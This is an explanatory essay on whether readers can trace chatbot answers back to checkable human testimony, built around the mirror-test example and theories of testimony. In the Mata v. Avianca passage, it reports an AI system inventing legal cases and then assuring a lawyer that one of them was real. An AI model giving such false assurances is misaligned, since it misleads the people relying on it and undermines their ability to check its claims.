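# Can users trace an AI answer back to testimony they could check?

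## What an AI answer is and what it would mean to trace it

An AI answer is text that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generates in reply to a question. People read these answers in chatbots and, since 2024, in the summaries that Google and other search companies place above the links in search results. Many answers concern things the reader has never observed, such as how a drug trial came out, what a law provides, or what an animal did in a tank. Someone else observed or measured these things, or decided them in an official role, and left a statement or record. Tracing an answer means following it back, through everything that passed it on, to that person or record, which is usually called the original source.

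While preparing an experiment on when people check what chatbots tell them, reported in *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked a chatbot which non-primate animals were the first to show mirror self-recognition. On one run it answered bottlenose dolphins, which the researchers scored as correct. On another it answered Asian elephants, which they scored as wrong. In the mark test for self-recognition, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup devised in 1970, an experimenter marks a part of an animal's body that the animal cannot see, provides a mirror, and watches whether the animal uses the mirror to examine the mark. The question specifies non-primates because chimpanzees had passed the test long before any dolphin did.

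### Testimony

A reader who wants to know about the dolphins has to take someone's word for it. Philosophers call this relying on testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the term whenever one person tells another something, in court or out of it. In this report, testimony means a person's spoken or written statement that others may take as a reason to believe what it says. The entry sorts beliefs by their source. We believe there is a chair across the room because we see it, that we had eggs this morning because we remember it, and that a conclusion holds because we deduced it. When we believe something because somebody told us, the source is testimony. A belief can also rest on several of these sources at once.

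Without testimony, people would know very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* lists history, science, politics and our knowledge of one another among the things we learn largely from other people. We even learn our own dates of birth this way. David Hume wrote in 1748 that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from other people's reports. (This is the wording in Gelfert's 2018 encyclopedia entry, *Testimony*; the Internet Encyclopedia prints "more necessary".) Gelfert adds that most philosophers accept testimony as an important source of knowledge and disagree mainly about how and when we learn from it.

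Scientists depend on testimony too. Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss (2006), in *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant*, explain that they chose elephants partly because dolphins had recently passed the mirror test. Diana Reiss had run that dolphin study, but Joshua Plotnik and Frans de Waal did not co-author it, so they relied on what other people had reported.

### How a model produces an answer

A chatbot can answer from memory or with retrieval, and the two leave a reader with very different things to follow.

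An answer from memory draws only on the model's training. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and uses software to split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts the next token in stretches of this text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text, repeating this step until the answer is complete. If the question is about dolphins, the model doesn't open an article about them. Such articles have affected the weights, along with a vast amount of other text,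 but the weights contain no record of which document contributed what. A model can also generate a reference, with author, year and journal, by predicting it token by token like the rest of the answer.

An answer with retrieval adds a search:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages, and software copies passages from them into the model's input beside the question.
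3. The model generates its answer token by token, as before, with those passages now affecting the probabilities.
4. The model or the surrounding software attaches links to the pages.

Training still affects the third step, so the content of a sentence followed by a link may come from the linked page, from what the model learned in training, or from both.

The dolphin and elephant answers were both produced with retrieval. Yazan and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken. They turned on web search and instructed the model to write short answers and always link to the sources it had used. They set its temperature, which controls how the software picks tokens, to 0.7. At zero, it almost always takes the most probable token. At higher settings, less probable tokens get a chance, so the same question can lead to different answers. The researchers kept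 sampling until they had one correct and one incorrect answer. They discarded responses with broken links and trimmed a few words and links to give the two answers a similar structure. Participants could therefore see either a correct or an incorrect answer from the same model, with working links and a similar appearance.

Yazan and colleagues attribute the elephant answer to fame, since the elephant study became better known than the dolphin study and a number of web pages describe it as the first of its kind. They also saw AI-generated search summaries name the Eurasian magpie, a bird that passed a mirror test in 2008, and found Reddit posts and a Wikipedia article that may have caused the mistake. These errors may not last. The researchers had hoped to take their questions from a public collection of chatbot failures, but dropped most of that plan when they found that current models answered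 most of those questions correctly. But a sentence about dolphins reaches a reader by much the same route whether it is right or wrong.

### The path behind "bottlenose dolphins"

Suppose the link under the correct answer leads to a newspaper report like the one Deseret News published in 2001. The report calls bottlenose dolphins the first nonprimates to pass the test. It also names the researchers (Diana Reiss and Lori Marino), the aquarium, the journal and the date of the issue, which is enough for a reader to look up the journal article.

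The next step is the journal article, *Mirror self-recognition in the bottlenose dolphin*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on May 8, 2001. Reiss and Marino report that they exposed two dolphins to reflective surfaces and that both responded in ways consistent with using the mirror to look at marked parts of their bodies.

The article leads back to two people beside a pool. Science's *Are Dolphins Too Smart for Captivity?* (2011), by the journalist David Grimm, describes the scene at the New York Aquarium in 1998. In the mornings, before the shows, Reiss drew black triangles and circles on two dolphins, Tab and Presley, in places they could not see, and put a mirror in the tank while Marino watched from a distance. According to Deseret News, the researchers marked or "sham-marked" each animal a total of 16 times and videotaped the trials. A sham mark is a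 touch with a marker that contains water instead of ink, to control for the feel of the pen. So the path ends with two people who were in a position to see what happened, and with tapes that someone else could in principle watch.

The claim changes a little as it passes from source to source. Deseret News quotes Gallup, the inventor of the test, calling the results "not definitive" because he could not rule out that the dolphins took the image for another animal. A reader who sees only the words "bottlenose dolphins" doesn't learn of that doubt. Grimm writes that only chimpanzees and humans had passed before, whereas Reiss and Marino credit great apes more generally. Yazan and colleagues, explaining their own answer key, call the dolphins the first animals to show the ability, leaving out the chimpanzees. None of this changes the answer to the question, but a similar error in a drug dose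 could matter a good deal.

The word "first" needs separate evidence. Reiss and Marino could see what two dolphins did in front of a mirror, but not that no other non-primate had ever done it. For that they relied on the published record, which in their reading held convincing evidence only for humans and great apes. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, still treat the 2001 paper as the first demonstration in bottlenose dolphins, after two earlier studies that were merely suggestive. Being first also depends on publication. They tested belugas at the same aquarium between February and November 2001, and one whale passed a mark test, but the result appeared in a journal only in May 2026. "First to show" therefore has to mean something like "first in a published study that other researchers found persuasive". So a single sentence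 from a chatbot can rest on both what researchers saw at the pool and somebody's survey of the literature.

The elephant answer can also be traced to a real study. Plotnik and colleagues put a mirror nearly two and a half metres high in front of three elephants at the Bronx Zoo, and one of them, Happy, repeatedly touched the visible mark on her head with her trunk. The paper appeared online on October 30, 2006 and in print on November 7, more than five years after the dolphin paper, so the answer is wrong only in claiming that elephants came first.

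### Click, source check and corroboration

People speak loosely of "checking the sources", and the phrase covers at least three different acts.

A click means opening a link, whatever the reader then does with the page. Someone who opens the elephant paper, looks at the picture of Happy with her trunk to her forehead and closes the tab has clicked. Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, though an attractive one because software can log them easily. Yazan and colleagues' browser extension recorded which page a participant had open but not what they did there, so its counts cannot distinguish a careful reader from one who glanced and left.

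In a source check, the reader opens the cited source and sees whether it supports the claim, but this doesn't test whether the source is right. The check would work very well for the elephant answer if the link led to the journal article, because the abstract mentions "the recent discovery" of the ability in dolphins. The reader could learn within a minute that elephants were not the first. But if the link led to one of the web pages that call elephants the first, even a conscientious reader would find that the page matched the claim and would become more confident of something false.

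Corroboration means looking for the claim in some source other than the one cited. *Through the looking glass* (Loth, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2022) is a good example from science. It reviews criticisms of the earlier dolphin work, chiefly that the work lacked suitable controls and that its sorting of movements into "self-directed" and other kinds was open to dispute. It then reports a new test on four dolphins at two German zoos. The researchers put dye around both eyes of each animal, visible on one side and transparent on the other, and measured which side the dolphin turned towards the mirror. Three of the four spent significantly more time at the mirror when they wore a visible mark. The fourth ignored the mirror and appeared to use the surface of the water instead. These results, from a separate team using a different method, substantially support the claim that dolphins inspect marks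 on their own bodies. They do not support the claim that dolphins were first, because a test run in 2014 and 2015 is not evidence of what happened before 1998.

Corroboration is worth more when the second source is independent of the first. The 2001 dolphin paper, the 2006 elephant paper and the 2026 beluga paper all fit the view that dolphins came before elephants, but Reiss co-wrote all three. That is no reason to doubt her, though the three papers provide weaker corroboration than three independent sources would. A second chatbot that had searched the same web pages would add even less.

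### What a reader can test without anyone's word

Some answers don't need to be traced to a source. If a chatbot says that 17 times 24 is 408, a reader can multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add the two. The reader then believes the answer because of their own reasoning, so it doesn't matter whether it came from a mathematician or a chatbot. Readers can also check for themselves whether a short argument is valid, or how many times a word occurs in a paragraph they have in front of them. A link would add little in these cases because the reader already has the evidence.

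Readers can't check for themselves what Tab and Presley did in 1998, as they could check a sum. Both dolphins died within a few years of the experiment. Someone could test other dolphins, as Loth and colleagues did, to learn what dolphins can do, but the claim about Tab and Presley would still depend on what people at the aquarium saw and recorded.

Many answers mix the two kinds. Any reader can work out that 2001 comes before 2006, but must rely on the journal for the fact that the two studies appeared in those years. A working link lets the reader check one part of a claim that depends on testimony, namely whether the page contains the sentence the answer attributes to it. The reader still relies on other people for the rest, including what happened in the experiment, which the reader cannot observe.

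How much of the path from an AI answer back to the original testimony a reader must trace before belief is justified is a philosophical question. The standard could be the whole path, a page that supports the answer, or perhaps just a good track record for whatever produced it. Whether people check AI answers less than web search results is an empirical question, and the findings depend on whether a study counted clicks, source checks or attempts at corroboration. If people do check less, the practical question is which designs, such as different link placements or a warning beside the answer, have led more of them to check, and whether checking helped them tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

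## What theories of testimony ask of a hearer who cannot see the source

Philosophers developed their theories of testimony for conversations between people, and most of their examples are everyday ones, such as a friend saying he has a new puppy or a stranger saying the hotel is three blocks down the road. The hearer usually can't see what the statement is based on. The theories differ on what makes it reasonable to believe the speaker anyway, so they also differ on how much a reader needs to know about where a chatbot's answer, such as "bottlenose dolphins", came from.

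A theory might require the hearer to be able to follow the chain back to someone who was in a position to know. It might require only that a sound chain exist, whether or not the hearer can see it. Or it might require neither, and look just at the hearer's own reasons for trust. (Philosophers also dispute whether a chatbot's answer is testimony at all. A reader has to take the answer on trust either way, so the theories are worth applying.)

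### Reasons for trusting the speaker

Reductionists hold that testimony has no authority of its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if she has positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and those reasons don't ultimately rest on other testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater, which is a belief or doubt that counts against the testimony and that nothing else she knows resolves. The view goes back to Hume, who thought we trust witnesses only because we have seen their reports match the facts. Its main attraction is that it doesn't justify believing a random blogger merely because we have no reason to doubt them.

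Global reductionists think a hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer can reason that he probably does, because in the hearer's experience people mostly say true things. But it is hard to establish that people mostly say true things without relying on more testimony. A hearer who uses Bill's word to confirm Alice's, and Carly's to confirm Bill's, must eventually go back to Alice or find a fourth person. Nobody has time to personally verify a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. And as Elizabeth Fricker has argued, "testimony in general" may be too mixed a category for its overall reliability to be useful. For example, people are very reliable about which music they like and less so about politics.

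The global argument rests on experience of people telling the truth. To apply it to the dolphin answer, the reader would also need grounds for thinking that chatbots mostly pass on what people have truthfully reported. Fricker's complaint has some force here too, because the same chatbot answers questions about arithmetic, tax law and mirror tests, and it may be much better at some than at others.

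Local reductionists make a more modest demand, that the hearer have reasons for trusting this speaker on this occasion. Someone whose friend has announced a new puppy several times over the years, and who has visited and seen it each time, has such reasons. Critics reply that this condition is still too strict. Three-year-olds haven't had time to confirm much of what their parents tell them, yet they learn from it. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in following the directions, although she knows almost nothing about the stranger. Some local reductionists answer that the context gives her more reason to trust the stranger than it first appears.

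The dolphin answer is a hard case for a local reductionist, because nobody can go and watch Tab and Presley in front of their mirror. The reader could build up a record of the chatbot's earlier answers, but to check one about animals she would usually have to read an article or a book, which is more testimony. She can check its recipes and sums directly. But inferring from those that it is reliable on the history of animal psychology is the kind of leap that made global reductionism implausible. Taken strictly, then, local reductionism leaves almost nobody justified in believing the answer. If it admits reasons that rest partly on testimony she already accepts, a decent record of checked answers to similar questions would be enough to justify her belief.

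Even so, she wouldn't have to trace this particular answer. Her justification also wouldn't depend on whether a sound chain lay behind it, because reductionists consider only the evidence the hearer has. A reader with the same record who happened to get the elephant answer would be just as justified in believing it, even though it is false.

### A presumptive right to believe

Non-reductionists hold that a hearer needs no positive reasons to believe what a speaker says, as long as she has no undefeated defeater (a reason for doubt that has not itself been overturned). Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, based his argument on how children trust. He wrote that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would start weak and grow as they do, but it is strongest in childhood and experience later limits it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reid concluded that we have an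 innate faculty, comparable to perception, that makes us trust people who tell us things and is reliable enough to justify the resulting beliefs.

Opponents say this permits too many beliefs. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who finds a diary dropped by an alien, which seems to be written in English and to describe events on the alien's home planet. The finder has no reason to doubt the diary, but also no reason to suppose that the marks really are English or that aliens write diaries sincerely. Lackey thinks believing it would be irrational. Some non-reductionists report the opposite intuition and think the mistake is being too suspicious.

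A chatbot user knows far more about her source than the finder of the diary does, but it isn't obvious that a presumption in favour of speakers covers a chatbot. Reid based that presumption on natural human dispositions to tell the truth and to believe what we hear. Developers can train a model towards accurate answers, but the user would have to learn this fact about the product, and once she appeals to it she is offering positive reasons rather than relying on the presumption.

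If the presumption does extend to chatbots, the reader may believe "bottlenose dolphins" without tracing anything, provided that she has no defeater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish doubts a hearer has from doubts she ought to have given her evidence, and either kind can remove her justification. Someone who has watched the same chatbot give "dolphins" on one run and "elephants" on the next has a fairly serious defeater, whether or not it bothers her. She can answer it by opening the journal article. So a non-reductionist can treat a source check as a remedy for a specific doubt, which a reader without the doubt doesn't need.

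### Reasons on one side, reliability on the other

Several philosophers have tried to combine parts of both views. Fricker has argued that adults need positive reasons to accept testimony but young children don't. Lackey argues that the speaker must in fact be reliable and that the hearer needs some positive reasons, though only enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational.

Sanford Goldberg uses a pair of cases to argue that how good a hearer's belief is depends partly on what went on in the speaker's mind, even though the hearer can't inspect it. Wilma has known Fred for years as a reliable man, and he tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one case Fred knows this. In the other he is making it up, for the first time in his life, and it happens to be true. Wilma has the same reasons and a true belief in both cases, but she seems to have knowledge only in the first.

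On a hybrid view like Lackey's, a sound chain has to exist, but the reader doesn't have to see it. A working link and some experience of the chatbot would probably be enough on the reader's side. It is harder to say whether the chatbot was reliable, because that depends on how one describes the process. It may be very reliable if the process is "this model, with search, answering short factual questions". But if the process is "this model answering this question", the same settings produced both "dolphins" and "elephants", so a reader who got "dolphins" was to some degree lucky. We can't tell how lucky, because of the way Yazan and colleagues picked the two answers.

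Theories that make a hearer's justification depend mainly on the speaker's reliability also have trouble with cases where she can't judge that reliability. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, says that traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar, who isn't, says that another is clear. The hearer has no reason to trust one over the other, so it seems odd to call her justified in believing Rebecca and unjustified in believing Umar. A reader is in much the same position with two chatbots that have the same layout and the same confident prose, and following their links is one of the few ways she can tell which is reliable.

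### Whether the speaker has to know

A different debate concerns what testimony can pass on. If Gretchen knows that the bakery is closed and tells you, you can come to know it too. According to the transmission view, a hearer can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. Its defenders compare testimony to memory, since nobody can remember what they never knew. Many also hold that if the speaker knows something, and the hearer believes her and has no unanswered reasons to doubt what she says, then the hearer knows it too.

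This is a problem for the dolphin answer if a language model doesn't know anything, because the last speaker in the chain would have no knowledge to pass on. But Lackey has an influential counterexample, in which a creationist named Stella teaches biology to nine-year-olds. Stella has read the textbooks and tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does not believe and so does not know. Lackey argues that her pupils still come to know it from her. If Stella can pass on knowledge that she lacks, perhaps a model can too.

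Some transmission theorists have responded that Stella needn't know, so long as the first speaker knew in some way that didn't depend on testimony, as the biologists behind her textbooks presumably did. Lackey and others have offered counterexamples to this version too, but it is appealing for AI answers because it requires only that a sound chain lead back to such a speaker, not that the reader be able to follow it. Diana Reiss and Lori Marino watched the dolphins, so "two bottlenose dolphins inspected marks on their bodies" meets the requirement. "Dolphins were first" is harder to fit, because it rests on the published record. It seems better not to read the requirement strictly, since then no first speaker would have known this without testimony, and nobody could learn it from testimony, whether from a chatbot or from the journal.

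Lackey's other cases concern whether a speaker's reasons for doubt carry over to the hearer. Persia's eye doctor, who is usually trustworthy, mistakenly tells her that his drops have made her vision unreliable. She ignores him, sees a badger in the car park and later tells Fred about it. Persia doesn't know that there was a badger, because she has an undefeated reason to distrust her eyes. Lackey argues that Fred, who has never heard of the drops, does know. Readers of chatbots are often in Fred's position. For instance, a two-word answer leaves out Gallup's doubt about the dolphin results. Fred's belief is true because Persia's eyes were in fact working. When the missing doubt is correct, the reader ends up with a false belief and no warning.

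Suppose Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin told him. Kevin truthfully tells him that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has heard this directly from someone who knows, yet he doesn't seem to know it himself, because he would have believed Kevin even with strong evidence that Kevin was joking. Likewise, a reader who accepts whatever a chatbot produces might not know that an answer is true, even if it can be traced directly to the New York Aquarium.

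Some who think that testimony transmits also say that the hearer's belief rests on the speaker's own evidence. On this view, if a friend standing at the taco truck reports a long queue, the hearer's belief rests on what the friend can see. A case about two detectives is a problem for this view. Each tells you there was exactly one thief. Unknown to you, one has excellent evidence that it was Steph alone, and the other has excellent evidence that it was Seth alone. You seem justified in believing that there was one thief, although the two bodies of evidence together wouldn't support it. The case also shows what a hearer misses when she gets a conclusion without the evidence, since you would discover that the detectives disagree about the culprit only if you asked for their reasons.

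### Somebody who vouches

Defenders of the assurance view think that accounts based on evidence and reliability miss what happens when one person tells another something. The speaker invites the hearer to trust her and takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. On their account, this assurance is not evidence, but it at least partly justifies the hearer's belief. A fingerprint is evidence that someone visited the ice cream shop even if they left it by accident, whereas people can only give assurance intentionally. The assurance also gives the hearer a right to complain if the statement turns out to be false. An article in The Conversation about trusting ChatGPT compares a friend who promises to water your tulips with an automatic sprinkler. You may feel betrayed if the friend lets the tulips die, but if the sprinkler fails, it makes sense to feel disappointed, not betrayed.

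The dolphin answer does badly on this view. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a language model inherits the artifacts of people's testimony without the standing of a testifier, and supplies no speaker who assumes responsibility. An online essay, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, objects on similar grounds to people publishing such text as their own. Its author wants anyone who asserts something in public to stake some reputation on it, so that others can track how reliable they are. Reiss and Marino staked theirs on what they reported about two dolphins in a journal. The assurance view therefore comes closest to requiring a path the reader can use, because she can't accept anyone's assurance, or complain to anyone later, until she finds out who gave it.

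It is doubtful that this affects justification. Suppose a friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. The friend has assured you but not her. If you and Evelyn know the same things about the friend and are equally good judges of what people tell you, it is hard to see why your belief would be better justified than hers. Some assurance theorists add that the speaker must also be reliable, but Lackey objects that it is then unclear what the assurance contributes. A chatbot user is in something like Evelyn's position, because she receives through several intermediaries what scientists told the readers of a journal. She may have no one to complain to, but that doesn't by itself make her belief unjustified.

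### The cost of demanding a trace

None of these theories strictly requires a hearer to trace a statement before believing it. Someone worried about AI answers might understandably want to add a rule that hearers should not believe a claim unless they can trace it back to somebody who knew.

The objection is that people almost never trace what they learn from each other back to a source. They forget where they learned most of what they know. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer couldn't name a study that showed it or say who first told them. If knowledge required a traceable source, they wouldn't know this or even their own dates of birth. A rule meant for careless chatbot users would also imply that everyone else lacks most of their knowledge of history, geography and medicine.

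*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the best-known account of why beliefs like these are still rational. Hardwig opens with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including the link between smoking and lung cancer, and remarks that the list is virtually endless while he is finite. He proposes that a layman has good reason to believe a claim if he has good reason to believe that an expert has good reason to believe it. The layman needn't have the expert's evidence, and he may not be able to understand it. He can ask other experts whether this one is any good, but then he depends on them too. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, since a layman who insisted on it would end up with cruder and less well-tested beliefs.

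Scientists are laymen too for most purposes. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and the team then examined more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig suggests that either people can know such a result "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the community as a whole knows it. The claim that dolphins were first has the same structure on a smaller scale.

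Hardwig insists that the layman's reasons are evidence only that the expert knows what she is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this, and argues that one can do so and still agree that experts depend on one another. *Toward a Truly Social Epistemology* draws on Charles Babbage's account of the division of mental labour to argue that epistemologists have been wrong to impose a "personalist requirement" on testimony. Dropping that requirement would make room for systems in which no single person stands behind a result. Hardwig, however, requires the chain to end with someone who has the evidence, even if the layman never reaches that person, because nobody can establish a truth by investigating what other people believe about it.

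### Other people's monitoring

Hardwig leaves open how a layman who can't assess an expert avoids being fooled. Fricker answers that hearers must monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Goldberg and David Henderson reply that non-reductionists can require this too, since a hearer with a presumptive right to believe must still watch for defeaters. Yet some research in social psychology suggests that people are rather poor at telling when a statement is false. If that is right, and testimony is mostly reliable anyway, something besides the individual hearer's vigilance must be keeping it so.

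Much of what protects a hearer who cannot see the source is probably checking by other people. Hardwig writes that experts who argue in bad faith are a smaller danger to their peers than to laymen, because among peers "they will be found out". Speakers who expect this have a reason to be careful, and the layman benefits without doing anything. Goldberg describes a kind of belief that also relies on other people, in which a person assumes that if something had happened, she would have heard about it by now. That is reasonable when somebody is in a position to find out and would report it somewhere that reaches her.

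Gallup, later critics and the German team have all examined the 2001 dolphin paper in this way. Someone who read about the paper once and has forgotten where still relies, in effect, on all of them. So the reply to the objection is that ordinary hearers can do without tracing statements to their source, because other people inspect the statements they rely on, and some errors are corrected or stop circulating.

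### An answer with one reader

An AI answer differs in a way that matters for this reply, because the model generates it for one person in one conversation, and usually nobody else reads it. The elephant researchers would have spotted the mistake at once, but they never see the answer. If a newspaper printed the same mistake, thousands of people would read it, and one of them might be a zoologist. A chatbot could repeat the mistake to thousands of people one at a time and give others the correct answer. Comparing the two answers would give anyone a reason for doubt, but nobody is in a position to compare them.

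In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) recounts, had submitted fictitious cases generated by an AI system. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. No one was there to object while the citations stayed in the chat window. Once they were in a court filing, the opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. Review and correction may come into play when a person or institution takes up a model's output, as *Grounding Without Corrective Control* notes, but most answers are never taken up in this way.

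That leaves the reader as the only monitor, and she isn't well placed to judge the answer because she asked about something she didn't know. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a finished answer with no visible uncertainty, conflict or evidence leaves her little to do except accept or reject it. This argument is conceptual rather than measured, and it applies less well to answers with links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* sorts 489,283 pairs of chatbot replies and user responses by whether the user accepted the reply, challenged it or asked something like "Where does it say that?" It notes that a request for confirmation can send the user back to the system that made the claim, as it did the lawyer.

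Privacy can't be the whole problem, because plenty of human testimony also has an audience of one. A stranger may give a traveller directions to a hotel, or a doctor may explain a test result to a patient. But the traveller will soon find out whether the directions were right, and the doctor keeps notes, can lose her licence, and will be there next week to answer for what she said. The dolphin answer has neither safeguard, since the reader is unlikely to find out that it was wrong and no speaker remembers giving it.

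Chatbots do get some monitoring, but it applies to the system rather than to each answer. Researchers test models, users publish failures, and developers train new versions. Yazan and colleagues found, when they tried to reuse old chatbot failures, that known mistakes seem to go away, whatever the cause. This improves the track record, which a reductionist can count as a reason for the reader to trust the chatbot. But it doesn't help somebody who got the elephant answer last month. Newspapers print corrections for readers they have misled, whereas a developer who fixes a mistake doesn't normally go back to the people who received it.

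So the reply carries over only in part. Other people still scrutinise what Reiss and Marino published, and a reader can rely on that scrutiny just as she could before chatbots existed. But nobody monitors the last step, from the published page to the sentence on her screen. This suggests a much weaker demand than tracing everything: she would only have to trace the answer back to the first statement she reaches that other people have had a chance to criticise. Ordinary knowledge usually needs no tracing, since the statement was already public when the hearer met it. For the dolphin answer, she has to open one link. If it leads to the 2001 article, she can rely on a statement that specialists have argued over for years instead of a sentence that nobody else has read. A link to an obscure web page calling elephants the first would help her much less, because a page can be public without anyone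 who knows the subject having read it.

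## Whether an AI system is a witness, an instrument or a relay of other people's words

Only the reader can judge how well the sentence on her screen reflects the published page it came from. How she should judge this depends on whether she takes the chatbot to be a witness, an instrument or a relay of other people's words.

She might treat the system as a witness and ask, as she would of a person, whether it is in a position to know about dolphins and whether it is sincere. She might treat it as an instrument, like a thermometer, and ask only how often it has been right on questions like hers. Or she might treat it as a relay for what other people have said, in which case she has to find those people. She could believe "bottlenose dolphins" without opening a link if the system were a competent and sincere witness or an instrument with a good enough record. If it were a relay, she could do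 so only if she already had reason to think that it accurately passes on what people who know have said.

### A witness without beliefs

When a student says they come from Vermont, we assume they know where they come from and mean what they say. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a chatbot can neither know things nor be sincere, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. Knowledge, on most accounts, requires belief, and sincerity requires a distinction between what one believes and what one says. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reaches a similar conclusion. Philosophers usually require that a testifier intends to tell people something, can be held responsible for it, and is a fit object of trust. Freiman thinks that technologies meet none of these requirements.

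Freiman doesn't think the instrument model fits either. A fuel gauge shows half because the tank is half full, and philosophers ask whether that causal link is reliable and whether the driver can read the dial. With a chatbot, users also have to assess the content of its sentences. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that come from a non-human source in ordinary language. This category doesn't tell readers when to believe what they read.

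An earlier proposal comes closer to counting machines as witnesses. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, point out that a passenger learns her gate from an airport loudspeaker in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. They call a machine's output quasi-testimony if its designers built it to produce something that feels enough like testimony, and the output conforms to a norm like those that govern human testimony. Some philosophers hold that a machine can assert something only if it could also be insincere. Freiman and Miller find that requirement too strict, though some machines would meet it. Car makers set speedometers to read high, and a recorded message that "your call is third in line" may give whatever number the designers think will keep the caller from hanging up. In both cases the insincerity is the designers'. A chatbot's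 designers don't choose its individual answers, so asking about their sincerity reveals less.

Scholars still disagree about what to call AI output. Freiman (2024) sets out conditions for "AI-testimony", including that no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts AI testimony and sees no need to call it "quasi-testimony". Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, think the claim that chatbots make assertions deserves to be taken seriously, but that the objections to it are weighty.

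*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) argues that in practice we already treat AI outputs as testimony. People argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, and nobody does this with a thermometer. The paper's main target is the habit of making an exception when a chatbot describes its own inner states. For evidence, it relies mostly on readers recognising this behaviour in themselves, as Petruzella more or less admits. Even if the paper describes people's behaviour correctly, they may be wrong to treat a chatbot as a witness.

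Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) explains the same behaviour without assuming that the chatbot means anything. On several standard theories of meaning, a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, because no speaker intends anything by it. Mallory thinks users engage in make-believe. The best-known case is the secretary of Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. She had watched him build it, and still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. Weizenbaum thought she was deluded, whereas Mallory compares her to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. We play a similar game when we "ask" a calculator for a sum, but a calculator is worth believing because its outputs reliably match the right answers. The make-believe can't be the reason, since Ouija boards involve it too. Mallory leaves open when a chatbot's outputs are reliable in this way, which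 is a question for the instrument model.

A reader could also treat the chatbot as a witness for some purposes only. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists reason with models that resemble their targets in only some respects. An important difference for tracing is that a witness can say how she knows. If someone asked Diana Reiss how she knew that a dolphin had looked at its mark, she could describe what happened that morning and produce the tapes. If someone asked a chatbot how it knew, it would generate another answer, which may not describe how it arrived at the first.

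### Passing words on

Freiman and Miller tell a story, adapted from a film, about a constable on his rounds who wonders how his wife Betty is. He asks the paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to Betty's neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Betty's answer, "I'm fine", comes back through the same people. Only Betty vouches for her health, and the others are responsible only for passing the message on accurately. If the constable objects that she was ill this morning, the paperboy can fairly say that he doesn't know.

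But the constable can trace the story back, because each person remembers who told them. An answer with retrieval is a bit like the paperboy's, since it links to a page that may be its source. An answer from memory has no such link, and the model can't identify which of the many texts it was trained on contained the claim.

Losing track of who said what also makes it hard to count witnesses. In an example from *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, David decides that a group should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their claims from Eve, so David has only one witness, not two. The essay objects that text from language models consists of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses", which conceal such shared sources. The web pages that call elephants the first may well have copied one another, and each copy in the training text could still make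 "elephants" a little more probable.

One commenter on the essay argues that the complaint applies only to some kinds of writing, and compares two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that anyone can verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and the other contains veterans' first-person accounts of abuses in Vietnam. If a model had produced both posts, the number would be just as good, but the accounts would be worthless.

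Freiman rejects the idea that a chatbot relays the testimony of everyone who wrote its training text. If we treat the writers as one collective knower, we are back to saying things like "Google knows". Individually, the writers never meant to tell this reader anything. Freiman also worries that crediting them hides the responsibility of the companies that built the system. These objections are good when the model answers from its training alone, but much weaker when the answer links to the 2001 article, because Reiss and Marino meant to tell its readers what they saw.

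### Whether a source can give knowledge it lacks

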